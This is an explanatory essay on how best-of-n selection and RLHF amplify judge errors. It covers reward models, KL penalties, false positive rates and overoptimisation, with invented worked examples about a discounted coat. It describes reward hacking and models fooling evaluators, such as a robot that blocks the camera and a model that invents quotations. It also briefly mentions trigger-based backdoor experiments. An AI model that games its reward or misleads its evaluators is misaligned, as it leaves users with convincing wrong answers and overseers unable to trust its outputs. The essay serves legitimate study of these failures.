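# Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning as sources of outputs that fool a judge

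## Judges, wrong answers that pass, and two ways of optimising for approval

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one, so the same question can get a different answer on each try. Developers have two main ways to get answers that people like better. Best-of-n selection draws n answers, has a judge score them, and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that the model more often produces the sort of answers the judge scores highly.

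A judge approves or scores outputs. It can be a human evaluator, a second language model acting as grader, or a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Judges make mistakes, and a wrong answer that the judge accepts is a judge-fooling output. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF had made a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. It is less clear whether that effect requires training, or whether picking the judge's favourite from many ordinary attempts would have as large an effect.

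### Why a judge stands in for correctness

Some requests have no correct answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot. The only way to compare them is to ask which one a reader prefers.

More often a correct answer exists, but checking it takes too much work. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities, each further from the truth than the last. The first is correctness itself, which usually takes experts without a time limit to establish. The second is the rating that developers collect in practice, from one person in a hurry who may overlook a subtle error or approve an answer because it is assertive, long or flattering. The third is an automatic imitation of these ratings, which developers build because training needs a score for every attempt and people rate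 too slowly. The imitation has the raters' weaknesses and can add some of its own.

To find out how often a judge is wrong, researchers need a gold label, meaning the best available record of whether an output is correct, made independently of the judge. Gold labels can also be wrong. For the reading-comprehension questions that Wen and colleagues used, the gold label was the verdict of three to five people with no time limit.

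### One question, four answers

Suppose a coat costs £40 after a 20 per cent discount, and a model is asked for the original price. The right answer is £50, because £40 is 80 per cent of £50. The model answers four times, and a person with a minute to spare scores each answer from 0 to 10, accepting any that gets 6 or more. The scores in the table are invented.

| Answer | Gold label | Judge's score | Accepted? |
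|---|---|---|---|
| "£50. The sale price is 80 per cent of the old one, and 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50." | Right | 7 | Yes |
| "80% is 40 so 10% is 4, no, 5, so then 100% would be 50 I think" | Right | 4 | No |
| "£20." | Wrong | 1 | No |
| "£48. To reverse a 20 per cent discount, take 20 per cent of £40, which is £8, and add it back." | Wrong | 8 | Yes |

The judge correctly rejects the £20 answer, because a coat can't cost less before a discount than after it. It also rejects the clumsy answer, which is right, but this is a different kind of error from accepting a wrong answer. The judge gives the highest score of the four to the £48 answer, which is wrong but names a method, shows the steps and gets every sum right. The discount was 20 per cent of the old price, and the answer adds back 20 per cent of the new one. The judge would have noticed the error if it had taken 20 per cent off £48, which gives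 £38.40 rather than the sale price.

If the judge only grades answers, the mistake does limited harm, because the model gives the £48 answer no more often than before. The mistake does more harm when the score determines which answer a user sees or which answers the model learns to give.

### How a reward model learns, and how selection and training use it

A person cannot score millions of answers, so a reward model usually takes over. Its training data are comparisons: people see two answers to one prompt and say which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The developers then take a language model, replace its output layer with one that yields a single number, and adjust it until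 preferred answers tend to get the higher number. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of preferring A, and a gap of 3 to 95 per cent. If enough raters fall for answers like £48, the reward model will learn to score such answers highly, because nothing in the data marks them as wrong.

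The comparisons also don't record why a rater chose one reply over another. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, somebody asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the longer reply, but the reason could have been the name, the caution or the length. The reason has to be inferred from many such pairs when the reward model is trained, and it is sometimes inferred wrongly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested whether reward models preferred summaries that people had improved with small edits. When the edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6 per cent of the time. The model favoured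 length more than the people whose preferences it was trained to predict.

Best-of-n selection is the simpler use of such a score. The reference model, which is the model before the optimisation under study, answers the same prompt n times, the judge scores each answer, and the user gets the top one. With n = 4 and the judge in the table, the top answer is £48. The weights don't change, so the next prompt starts from the same model. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computing on a query, often use related techniques. Some papers call best-of-n "rejection sampling", but Lambert keeps that term for a procedure in which developers also train the model on the winning answers, which changes its weights.

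RLHF uses the score to change the model. Before the method was applied to chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots using people's comparisons of pairs of short clips, with feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agents' interactions. With a language model, the model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers a little more probable and low-scoring ones a little less. Then the changed model answers again. After many rounds, it gives the kind of answer that the reward model scores highly on its first try, so no one has to draw several and choose. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving too far from the reference model because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a model that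 drifts freely may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. The reference model is most often one that has learned to follow instructions from written examples, but it can also be the product of earlier reinforcement learning, in which case "before training" means only before the latest training.

### Measuring what goes wrong

Describing either method requires two scores. The proxy score is what the method pushes up, such as the reward model's score. The gold score measures what the developers want, such as the share of answers that the gold label marks as correct. The two usually rise together early on, because a useful judge is right more often than not. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that both best-of-n and reinforcement learning can push the proxy score to a point where the gold score begins to fall.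 Optimising past that point is overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime where a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward.

Overoptimisation is a fact about averages, so it is different from judge-fooling. A method can raise the average gold score and still let through convincing errors like £48, if its gains on other answers outweigh them.

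The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, is a more relevant measure. In the table it is one in two. Because it excludes right answers, a model does not raise it merely by being right more often. But it can still mislead. Suppose a model gets 40 questions in 100 wrong and the judge accepts 10 of those 40 answers, a false positive rate of 25 per cent. A better model gets 10 wrong and the judge accepts 5, a rate of 50 per cent. The better model's errors are harder to catch, but users meet half as many answers that fool the judge. A comparison of selection with training should therefore give both the false positive rate and the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted.

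A last measure describes how far a method has moved the model's behaviour. KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) compares the probabilities of the optimised outputs with those of the reference model, and its unit here is the nat. Say that the reference model gives the £48 answer one time in twenty. After some optimisation it comes up one time in two, while the other answers keep their proportions among themselves. For each of the two outcomes, one multiplies the new probability by the natural logarithm of new over old, and then adds:

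0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.95) ≈ 1.15 − 0.32 = 0.83 nats

If nothing changes, the KL divergence is 0. If the £48 answer came up every time, it would be ln 20, or about 3 nats. The figure does not show whether the change was an improvement. It would also have been 0.83 if £50 had been the rare answer and had gone from one in twenty to one in two. Gao and colleagues also note that some changes to a model add KL divergence without raising either the proxy or the gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

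### Fooling a reward model, fooling a person and intending to deceive

Writing on this subject often conflates three things that can occur separately. An output fools a reward model when it receives a high score it does not deserve. It fools a person when the person accepts it even though it is wrong. The model that produced the output intends to deceive only if it treats the answer as false, in some sense, and gives it so that somebody will believe it.

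Many outputs fool a reward model but would not fool a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes a summarising model that was optimised very hard against an early reward model. The predicted preference kept rising while people liked the summaries less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The resulting summaries were long, poor and full of oddities, and a reader could see at a glance that something had gone wrong.

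Wen and colleagues give two reasons why fooling people is harder than fooling an automatic score. Simple automatic scores have crude flaws, so text that looks bad to any reader can still score well. And the model is trained on the reward model's scores, not on the verdicts of the people who will later evaluate it, so any trick it learns has to work on those people too. They also consider fooling people more harmful, since people can reject an output they recognise as bad. Some tricks should still transfer, however. If a reward model learned from people who are swayed by confident rhetoric, it will probably reward such rhetoric, and a model that produces it will then fool both the reward model and the people.

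A system can fool a judge without intending to. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which learning systems surprised their makers, retells the story of a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot put its claw between the camera and the object, and the people watching approved because it seemed to have a grip, though it had not grasped the object. Positions that looked like grasping earned reward, so the robot came to repeat them without needing any notion of what the watchers believed.

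With best-of-n selection the case is plainer still. The model that wrote the £48 answer may simply have made a common slip, as a pupil might, and the choice among the four answers was made by the judge. Reward model and user can both end up deceived although nothing in the process aimed at deceiving them. (A model could of course have such an aim for other reasons, and selection would then favour its more successful attempts.)

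Wen and colleagues call the effect they reported "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended" by the developers. They contrast it with experiments in which researchers deliberately brought about misleading behaviour, for example by instructing a model to deceive people subtly or by training it to write vulnerable code whenever a certain trigger appeared. The distinction concerns the intentions of the people who built the system, though it can be misread as a claim about the model's. A rise in the false positive rate cannot establish whether a model has intentions of its own.

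### As many errors, or the same errors

Selection and training against the same judge can be compared by how many judge-fooling outputs they produce and by what kind, and the two comparisons may give different results. Both methods could yield the same number of accepted wrong answers, while selection returned only slips like £48, which the model was already making, and training introduced something the model had hardly ever done, such as inventing a quotation to support a wrong answer. Someone deciding how far to trust an accepted answer needs the number, but the kind matters more for deciding whether to blame the judge, the original model or the training.

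Two terms help with the second reading. A surfaced error is a judge-fooling output that the reference model already produces often enough that n draws would plausibly include it. A learned error is a judge-fooling output that becomes common only because training changed the weights. The £48 answer is a surfaced error when n is sixteen, because it appears in one draw in twenty and so has a 56 per cent chance of turning up at least once.

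The two differ only in degree. A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token, and those are almost never exactly zero, although some sampling settings cut off the least likely tokens. Almost any error that a model makes after reinforcement learning was therefore possible before it, even if very unlikely. The exact wording of any long answer is also very unlikely, so a useful error rate has to count a type of error, such as adding the discount back to the wrong price, however it is worded.

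Whether an error appears among the sampled answers depends as much on the number of draws as on the error's rate. An error that the reference model makes once in 10,000 answers has about one chance in 600 of appearing in sixteen draws. It would almost certainly appear in the 60,000 draws that Gao and colleagues used in one experiment. If RLHF then made the error common, it would count as learned when compared with a product that draws sixteen answers, but as surfaced when compared with that experiment.

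## How best-of-n selection concentrates a judge's mistakes

Best-of-n selection leaves the reference model and the judge unchanged, and returns one of the n answers the model wrote. Because it picks the answer the judge scores highest, wrong answers that the judge scores highly are more likely to reach users than other wrong answers. They make up most of the wrong answers users see, and their share grows with n.

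### How much likelier an answer can become

Selection can't return an answer unless the model draws it at least once. If the model gives an answer with probability p on each try, and the draws are independent, then all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. It therefore appears among the n draws with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

This is also the highest probability that best-of-n will return the answer, and it applies only if no other answer scores higher. The expression is at most n × p, so best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was before. The same limit applies to a whole type of answer, however worded, if p is the probability of that type.

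*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a particular answer when no two possible outputs have the same score. Let F be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than that answer, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower, so that F − G = p, the chance of drawing the answer. Best-of-n returns the answer when all n draws score no higher and at least one of them is the answer, which happens with probability F^n − G^n.

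The model gives the £48 answer to the coat question one time in twenty, and the judge scores it above everything else, so F is 1 and G is 0.95. Best-of-4 returns this answer 19 per cent of the time, best-of-16 56 per cent, and best-of-100 99 per cent. By then it is almost twenty times as likely as it was without selection, and its probability can't rise much further because the maximum is 1. Selection makes an equally common answer in the middle of the judge's ranking, with F at 0.5 and G at 0.45, less likely. Best-of-4 returns that answer only 2 per cent of the time, and best-of-16 practically never does.

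### How far selection moves the model's behaviour

The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula. Rank all possible outputs by score, and let u be an output's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n draws has density n × u^(n−1), which equals n at the very top and is close to nothing further down. Averaging the natural logarithm of that density over the outputs that selection returns gives

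KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula doesn't depend on the judge, so sixteen draws give 1.84 nats whether the judge is excellent or useless. The table lists the formula's values alongside the chances of drawing two kinds of error, one that the model makes once in 100 answers and one that it makes once in 10,000.

| n | KL formula (nats) | Chance of drawing a 1-in-100 error | Chance of drawing a 1-in-10,000 error |
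|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% | 0.16% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | almost 100% | 10% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | almost 100% | 99.8% |

KL divergence grows slowly with n. Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 takes sixty times as much compute and adds about 4 nats, but the rarer error goes from turning up occasionally to turning up almost every time.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is in general an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. It is exact only in an idealised case where every draw is a new output with its own score. It is close to the true value when n² times the probability of the model's most likely output is far below 1, which is usually true for long answers and modest n. For short answers it can be badly off. In their example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the judge prefers 1. Selection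 can at most make every output 1, a shift of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

The figure also depends on what counts as an output. At n = 16, the distribution of full answer texts for the coat question may have moved by nearly 1.84 nats. The distribution has moved by about 1.0 nats if we sort the answers into two types, £48 and all others.

### A judge that accepts or rejects

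Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30 per cent of the time, and a judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. The judge only accepts or rejects each answer, so best-of-8 returns a random accepted answer, or a random answer if the judge rejects all eight.

Each draw is right and accepted with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the judge accepts 34 per cent of draws. It rejects all eight draws with probability 0.66^8, or 3.6 per cent. In the other 96.4 per cent of cases, the returned answer is a random accepted one, which is right with probability 0.27/0.34, or about 79 per cent.

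| | One draw | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 27% | 76.6% |
| Right and rejected | 3% | 0.2% |
| Wrong and accepted | 7% | 19.8% |
| Wrong and rejected | 63% | 3.4% |
| All wrong answers | 70% | 23% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 85% |

Selection has cut the share of wrong answers from 70 per cent to 23 per cent, but the judge accepts 85 per cent of those that remain, compared with 10 per cent of wrong answers before selection. The false positive rate rose because selection removed nearly all the wrong answers that the judge could recognise. The model still writes the same answers with the same probabilities, and the judge reacts to each of them as it did before, so the higher rate doesn't show that the model has learned to persuade.

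The shrinking denominator accounts for only part of the rise. Wrong answers that the judge accepts also grow from 7 per cent of everything the user sees with one draw to 20 per cent with eight. Users who trust accepted answers will therefore see more false ones, because they see more accepted answers, both right and wrong. An accepted answer is right 79 per cent of the time in both cases.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a general version of this result. If a is the chance that a draw is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted, then the probability of returning a right answer is

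(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

In his set-up, the system returns nothing when the judge rejects every draw. As n grows, the second factor rises towards 1, so success levels off at a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. With the numbers above, that limit is 79 per cent. The judge has accepted every wrong answer the system returns, so the false positive rate on returned answers is 100 per cent by construction, even at n = 1.

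The outcome is much worse on a hard question. With the same judge and a model that is right only 1 per cent of the time, a single draw is wrong and accepted 9.9 per cent of the time, and right and accepted 0.9 per cent of the time. Best-of-8 raises the share of right answers from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, but wrong answers that the judge accepts rise from about 10 per cent of outputs to 55 per cent. Selection mostly replaces wrong answers that the judge would have rejected with wrong answers that it accepts, and with enough draws these accepted wrong answers would make up more than nine in ten of the answers returned.

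### How realistic the example is

The calculation assumes that the draws are independent, that the judge's error rates are fixed for the question, and that ties are broken at random. Independent draws are easy to arrange for one question. A model's average score over many questions is harder to use in the formula, because it does not show how much the questions vary in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small openly available model, has an average success rate of 27 per cent on 128 problems from a mathematics benchmark. If the problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96 per cent of them. The measured figure is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

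Best-of-n selection fools the judge much more often when questions vary in difficulty. Suppose the model's 30 per cent accuracy in the worked example is an average over two equal groups of questions, one it gets right 59 per cent of the time and one it gets right 1 per cent of the time. Best-of-8 then leaves 51 per cent of answers wrong, compared with 23 per cent if all questions were equally hard. The share of answers that are wrong but accepted rises from 20 to 31 per cent, and nearly all of these come from the harder group.

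It is also optimistic to assume that a judge accepts only 10 per cent of wrong answers. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language models that had judged another model's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A judge picked at random from the eight accepted 93.1 per cent of right answers and 50.7 per cent of wrong ones. With those rates in the worked example, and the model still right 30 per cent of the time, selection could raise the share of right answers to at most 44 per cent, and the other 56 per cent would be wrong answers that the judge had accepted.

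The example also uses the same judge to pick the answer and to work out the false positive rate. In practice, a reward model might pick the answer and a person might then read it. If the person's mistakes were independent of the reward model's, the person would still accept 10 per cent of the returned wrong answers. Selection makes errors harder for a second judge to catch only to the extent that both judges make the same mistakes. Language models seem to share many of their mistakes. Of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers, a third fooled at least six of the eight judges. If the judges were independent and each accepted half of wrong answers, about 15 per cent would. Measuring how far people and reward models share their mistakes needs experiments with people.

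### A judge that gives grades

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) distinguishes verification, where a judge accepts or rejects each candidate separately, from ranking, where it picks the best of several. Most reward models are used for ranking, where the accuracy of the judge's highest scores matters far more than its average accuracy.

The coat question shows how large the difference can be. Give the four answers these probabilities, which are invented like the scores:

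| Answer | Gold label | Judge's score | Probability per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| "£48", with neat steps | Wrong | 8 | 5% |
| "£50", clearly explained | Right | 7 | 60% |
| "£50", muddled | Right | 4 | 10% |
| "£20" | Wrong | 1 | 25% |

A single draw is right 70 per cent of the time. Best-of-3 is right 84 per cent of the time, because three draws will probably include a clear £50 answer and only occasionally a £48 one. Accuracy then falls to 44 per cent with best-of-16 and less than 1 per cent with best-of-100, because a hundred draws almost always contain a £48 answer, which the judge always scores highest. The average proxy score keeps rising, from 5.3 with one draw to 7.0 with three and 7.6 with sixteen. This is overoptimisation, and it happens even though the judge misscores only one answer in twenty, by one point.

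If the same judge accepted every answer scoring 6 or more, both the clear £50 and the £48 would pass, and selection would choose between them at random. As the model made more draws, the share of right answers would rise to 60/65, or 92 per cent, and level off. The threshold protects the user here because it ignores the difference between a 7 and an 8, which is the judge's mistake.

Iyengar's result for ranking is that, as n grows, the chance of returning a right answer approaches the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores, rather than among all accepted answers. This can be better or worse, depending on the judge and the task. On MATH-500, picking the answer scored highest by a pool of weak verifiers gave the right answer 86 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for picking among answers that a language-model judge had accepted. On GPQA, a set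 of difficult science questions, the same top-score method was right only about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 per cent for a single judge call per answer.

### Quality plus error

Each graded score can be treated as the sum of the answer's real quality and the judge's error. Best-of-n selection picks the highest total, regardless of how much of it is error, so the returned answer tends to be both good and overrated. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

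Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an answer's quality and an independent error, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Quality and error then each contribute half of the winning score on average. Best-of-16 returns an answer that is, on average, 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical draw, and the judge overrates it by the same amount. With 1,000 draws, both figures are about 2.3. Selecting with a perfect judge would raise quality by 1.8 standard deviations with 16 draws and 3.2 with 1,000. The overrating grows with n, but the quality of the selected answer also keeps rising.

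How much best-of-n selection concentrates a judge's mistakes depends on how rare very large errors are. A bell curve has light tails, meaning that extreme values become rare so quickly that a high total of quality and error is much more likely to come from two moderate values than from one enormous one. For example, a quality of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a quality of 0 with an error of 4. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently light tails, and if quality has no upper limit, then the expected quality of answers above a score threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold is close to what best-of-n does as n increases.

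Heavy-tailed errors have the opposite effect. If a judge's error exceeds x with probability 1/x², while quality still follows a bell curve, error raises the score of one answer in a hundred by 10 or more. Only about one answer in 3.5 million has a quality of 5 or more. Almost every extremely high score therefore comes from a very large error on an ordinary answer. As n grows, selection improves quality at first, since moderately high scores still partly reflect quality, but at very large n the expected quality falls back to that of a single random draw, even though the selected answer's score is high.

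It is hard to tell which case applies to a real reward model. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of randomly sampled text. Because sampling is an inefficient way to probe the extreme tail, they also searched directly for token sequences that one reward model scores highly. The two methods bear on different risks. Best-of-n also samples its answers, and with n = 16 it seldom gets past the top few per cent of the judge's scores, so a very large error that only a directed search could find poses little danger to it.

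Light tails are also not enough by themselves, because the theorem requires errors to be independent of quality. In the coat example, no error can be larger than the ten-point scale, so the tails are as light as possible, yet selection still returns a wrong answer nearly every time because the judge overrates one particular mistake. Judges tend to overrate wrong answers that look like good ones, so in practice independence is probably the less likely of the two assumptions to hold.

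### When more draws must eventually hurt

An imperfect judge does not always harm best-of-n selection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same amount to every score. Every score is wrong, but the judge still ranks answers perfectly, so best-of-n improves with every extra draw. Quality declines with more draws only if the judge ranks worse answers above better ones among the answers it scores highest.

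Khalaf and colleagues make this precise. They replace each proxy score with its percentile among the reference model's outputs, and then consider the average true reward of outputs at each percentile. They assume that true reward is bounded and changes smoothly near both ends of the scale. On their account the slopes at the two ends determine which of four patterns appears as n grows:

| True reward at the bottom of the judge's ranking | True reward at the top | Effect of more selection |
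|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Steady improvement |
| Rising | Falling | Improvement, then decline |
| Falling | Rising | Decline, then improvement |
| Falling | Falling | Decline from the start |

The condition for an eventual decline in true reward as n grows is that true reward falls as the proxy score approaches its maximum. On average, the best of n draws sits n/(n + 1) of the way up the ranking by proxy score, which is the 94th percentile for n = 16, the 99th for n = 100 and the 99.9th for n = 1,000. Increasing n moves the selected answer closer to the maximum score, so if true reward falls there, the expected true reward of the selected answer must eventually fall too. Heavy-tailed error meets this condition, but bell-curve error doesn't, because the highest-scoring answers are still the best ones on average.

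The eventual fall in quality may begin only when n is very large. If quality starts to fall only in the top 0.01% of the judge's ranking, a product that picks the best of sixteen answers will hardly ever be affected. The theorem gives no general figure for the turning point. Khalaf and colleagues propose finding it by comparing proxy and true scores on a set of sample answers, which requires true scores for those answers.

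They also claim that the curve can have at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, which appears to be too strong. The coat example becomes a counterexample if we add one more answer, a £50 answer that checks its own result, which the model gives once in 10,000 draws and the judge scores at 9. The share of right answers still rises to 84 per cent at n = 3 and falls below 2 per cent at n = 100. But at n = 60,000 the model has almost certainly produced the checked answer, and the share rises to 99.8 per cent, so the curve turns twice. This doesn't affect the argument about an eventual decline, which concerns only the top end of the ranking, but someone who sees quality fall as n grows can't assume that it will keep falling.

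In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) give a worst-case bound on how far the true reward of best-of-n can fall below that of an ideal way of answering. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first reflects the risk that none of the n samples is good. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n and is larger when the reference model seldom produces the ideal answers. The second grows as √n × ε, where ε is the typical size of the judge's error on the reference model's own answers (the root of the mean squared error).

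The √n arises because selection can make an answer at most n times as likely as before. The mean squared error on returned answers is therefore at most n times what it was, and the typical error at most √n times. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the judge is typically off by 0.05, its typical error on the returned answer could be as large as 0.2 with 16 draws and 0.5 with 100. With 400 draws it could be 1, the full length of the scale, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

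As n grows, one term shrinks and the other grows, so the guarantee is best at some intermediate n. That n grows roughly as the inverse of the judge's error raised to the two-thirds power, so a judge with an eighth of the error allows about four times as many draws. Huang and colleagues also prove that the √n growth can occur, by constructing cases in which the judge overrates answers that the model rarely gives. Many judges with the same average error will do much better than in those cases, but we can't identify those judges from average error alone, because it is measured on ordinary answers and the damage depends on the few that the judge ranks highest.

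## How reinforcement learning turns a rare success with the judge into a habit

Best-of-n selection can make an answer at most n times as likely. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each round of training starts from the model the previous round produced. A small rise in an answer's probability, repeated a hundred times, can turn something the model almost never wrote into its usual reply.

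### One update

RLHF mostly uses policy-gradient methods, where "policy" is the technical word for the model's probabilities and the gradient is the direction in which to change the weights. Suppose the model draws eight answers to the coat question: five clear £50 answers, two £20 answers and one £48 answer. The judge gives them 7, 1 and 8 points each, so the average is 5.6. The algorithm subtracts this average from every score. The difference, called the advantage, is +1.4 for each £50 answer, −4.6 for each £20 answer and +2.4 for the £48 answer. The weights then change according to

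change in weights = step size × average of (advantage × gradient of ln P(answer))

Training pushes up the probability of the single £48 answer more strongly than that of any one £50 answer, and it lowers the probability of the £20 answers. About a third of batches of eight contain at least one £48 answer.

Lambert explains that several common algorithms give every token in an answer the same advantage, so the mistaken step in the £48 answer, taking 20 per cent of the sale price, becomes more likely along with the correct sums around it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older and more elaborate algorithm, trains another model to estimate how much each token contributed, but that model also learns from the judge's scores.

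Over the next few rounds, training mainly removes the £20 answers, as the developers want. Once these are gone, the average score is close to 7 and a clear £50 answer has almost no advantage left. If the output ever becomes half £48 answers and half £50 answers, the average is 7.5. The correct £50 answer then scores below average, so each further update makes it rarer.

PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. If the limit is 20 per cent, the algorithm stops pushing up a favoured token's probability once it exceeds 1.2 times its value when the model generated the batch. This makes training steadier but doesn't limit the eventual change, since twenty successive increases of 20 per cent multiply a probability by 38.

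### Where the KL penalty would stop it

What does limit the eventual change is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With the penalty, training tries to maximise

average score − β × KL divergence from the reference model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, give the well-known solution:

new probability = reference probability × exp(score / β) / Z

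Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula follows from balancing the score against the penalty. Per unit of probability moved from one answer to another, the average score rises by the difference between their scores, and the penalty rises by β times the difference between the logarithms of the factors by which their probabilities have already grown. At the optimum, these two increases are equal for every pair of answers, so if one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to the other have grown by a factor of e^(1/β).

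Applied to the invented scores and probabilities for the coat question, the formula gives these results:

| β | "£48" | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5% | 70% |
| 4 | 8% | 84% |
| 2 | 11% | 87% |
| 1 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | about 1 in 40 million |

At β = 0.05, a one-point advantage in score multiplies an output's odds relative to another by e^20, or about 485 million. This factor depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. On the Bradley–Terry scale, an output with a one-point advantage would still lose 27 per cent of its comparisons with the other, but the model could produce it over the other almost every time.

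Best-of-n selection can also greatly change the relative odds of two answers, because it can make the lower-ranked one almost disappear. A fairer comparison with reinforcement learning is how much more common each method makes an answer. Suppose the reference model gives an answer once in 10 billion tries, and that answer scores one point above everything else. Best-of-16 raises its frequency to at most 1.6 in a billion, while the reinforcement learning optimum at β = 0.05 raises it to nearly 5 per cent of all answers.

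The size of the judge's error also matters in reinforcement learning, whereas best-of-n depends only on how the judge ranks the answers. If the judge gave the £48 answer 80 points instead of 8, best-of-n would return it as often as before, since it was already at the top. Under the formula, the extra 72 points would multiply its odds by e^(72/β). Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n also solves a KL-penalised problem, with β = 1/(n − 1) and a different score, which is essentially the logarithm of the share of the reference model's answers that an answer equals or beats. An answer that beats all the others already has the highest possible score, however much the judge overrates it. Sessa and colleagues therefore conjecture that a score based on rank is harder to exploit than the raw score.

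Training often stops long before it reaches the optimum, so the formula describes where the updates lead rather than what a released model does. Lambert reports that many programs for training reasoning models, which are often scored by automatic checks of their answers, turn the penalty off entirely. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, however rare that answer was at the start.

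### A trick that starts at one in 100,000

Suppose that a model invents a quotation to support a wrong answer once in 100,000 tries, and that the judge prefers such answers to all others. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each training step multiplies the odds of such an answer by e^0.1, an increase of about 10.5 per cent. The odds start at 1 to 99,999, so after ln(99,999)/0.1 steps, or about 115, the model invents a quotation in half its tries.

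| Training steps | Share of answers with the trick |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 28 | 0.016% |
| 50 | 0.15% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 115 | 50% |
| 150 | 97% |

With best-of-16 and the same judge, users see the trick in about 1.6 of every 10,000 answers. Training reaches that rate after 28 steps and continues to raise it. Someone who read a hundred of the model's answers after 50 steps would probably see nothing unusual, but after another hundred steps almost every answer would use the trick.

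A KL penalty can stop the growth early. If the trick scores one point above other answers and the penalty coefficient β is 0.2, its odds can grow by a factor of at most e^5, or about 148, which raises its share of answers from about 0.001 per cent to about 0.15 per cent. With β = 0.05, almost every answer can end up using the trick.

The constant rate is an optimistic assumption about training speed. A rare answer is seldom in the batch, so the average push it receives is proportional to its probability. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified model that has a separate adjustable number for each possible output. They prove that when one output scores far enough above the rest, its probability rises within a time inversely proportional to its initial value. With the same step size as in the example, a trick that starts at one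 in 100,000 would then need roughly a million steps instead of 115.

Real language models fall somewhere between these cases. The same weights produce all their outputs, so rewarding a common answer that cites a source can also raise the probability of a rare one that invents a quotation. The size of this effect depends on the model and the trick. The figure of 115 illustrates compounding and is not a forecast.

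### Errors that training never samples

Training can directly reinforce only answers the model has produced. With 1,024 answers in each batch, a trick that occurs once in 100,000 tries first appears after about 98 steps on average, assuming its probability hasn't changed in the meantime. With 16,384 answers in each batch, it first appears after about six steps. Each batch covers many prompts, so a trick that works on all of them has many more chances to appear than one that works on a single prompt.

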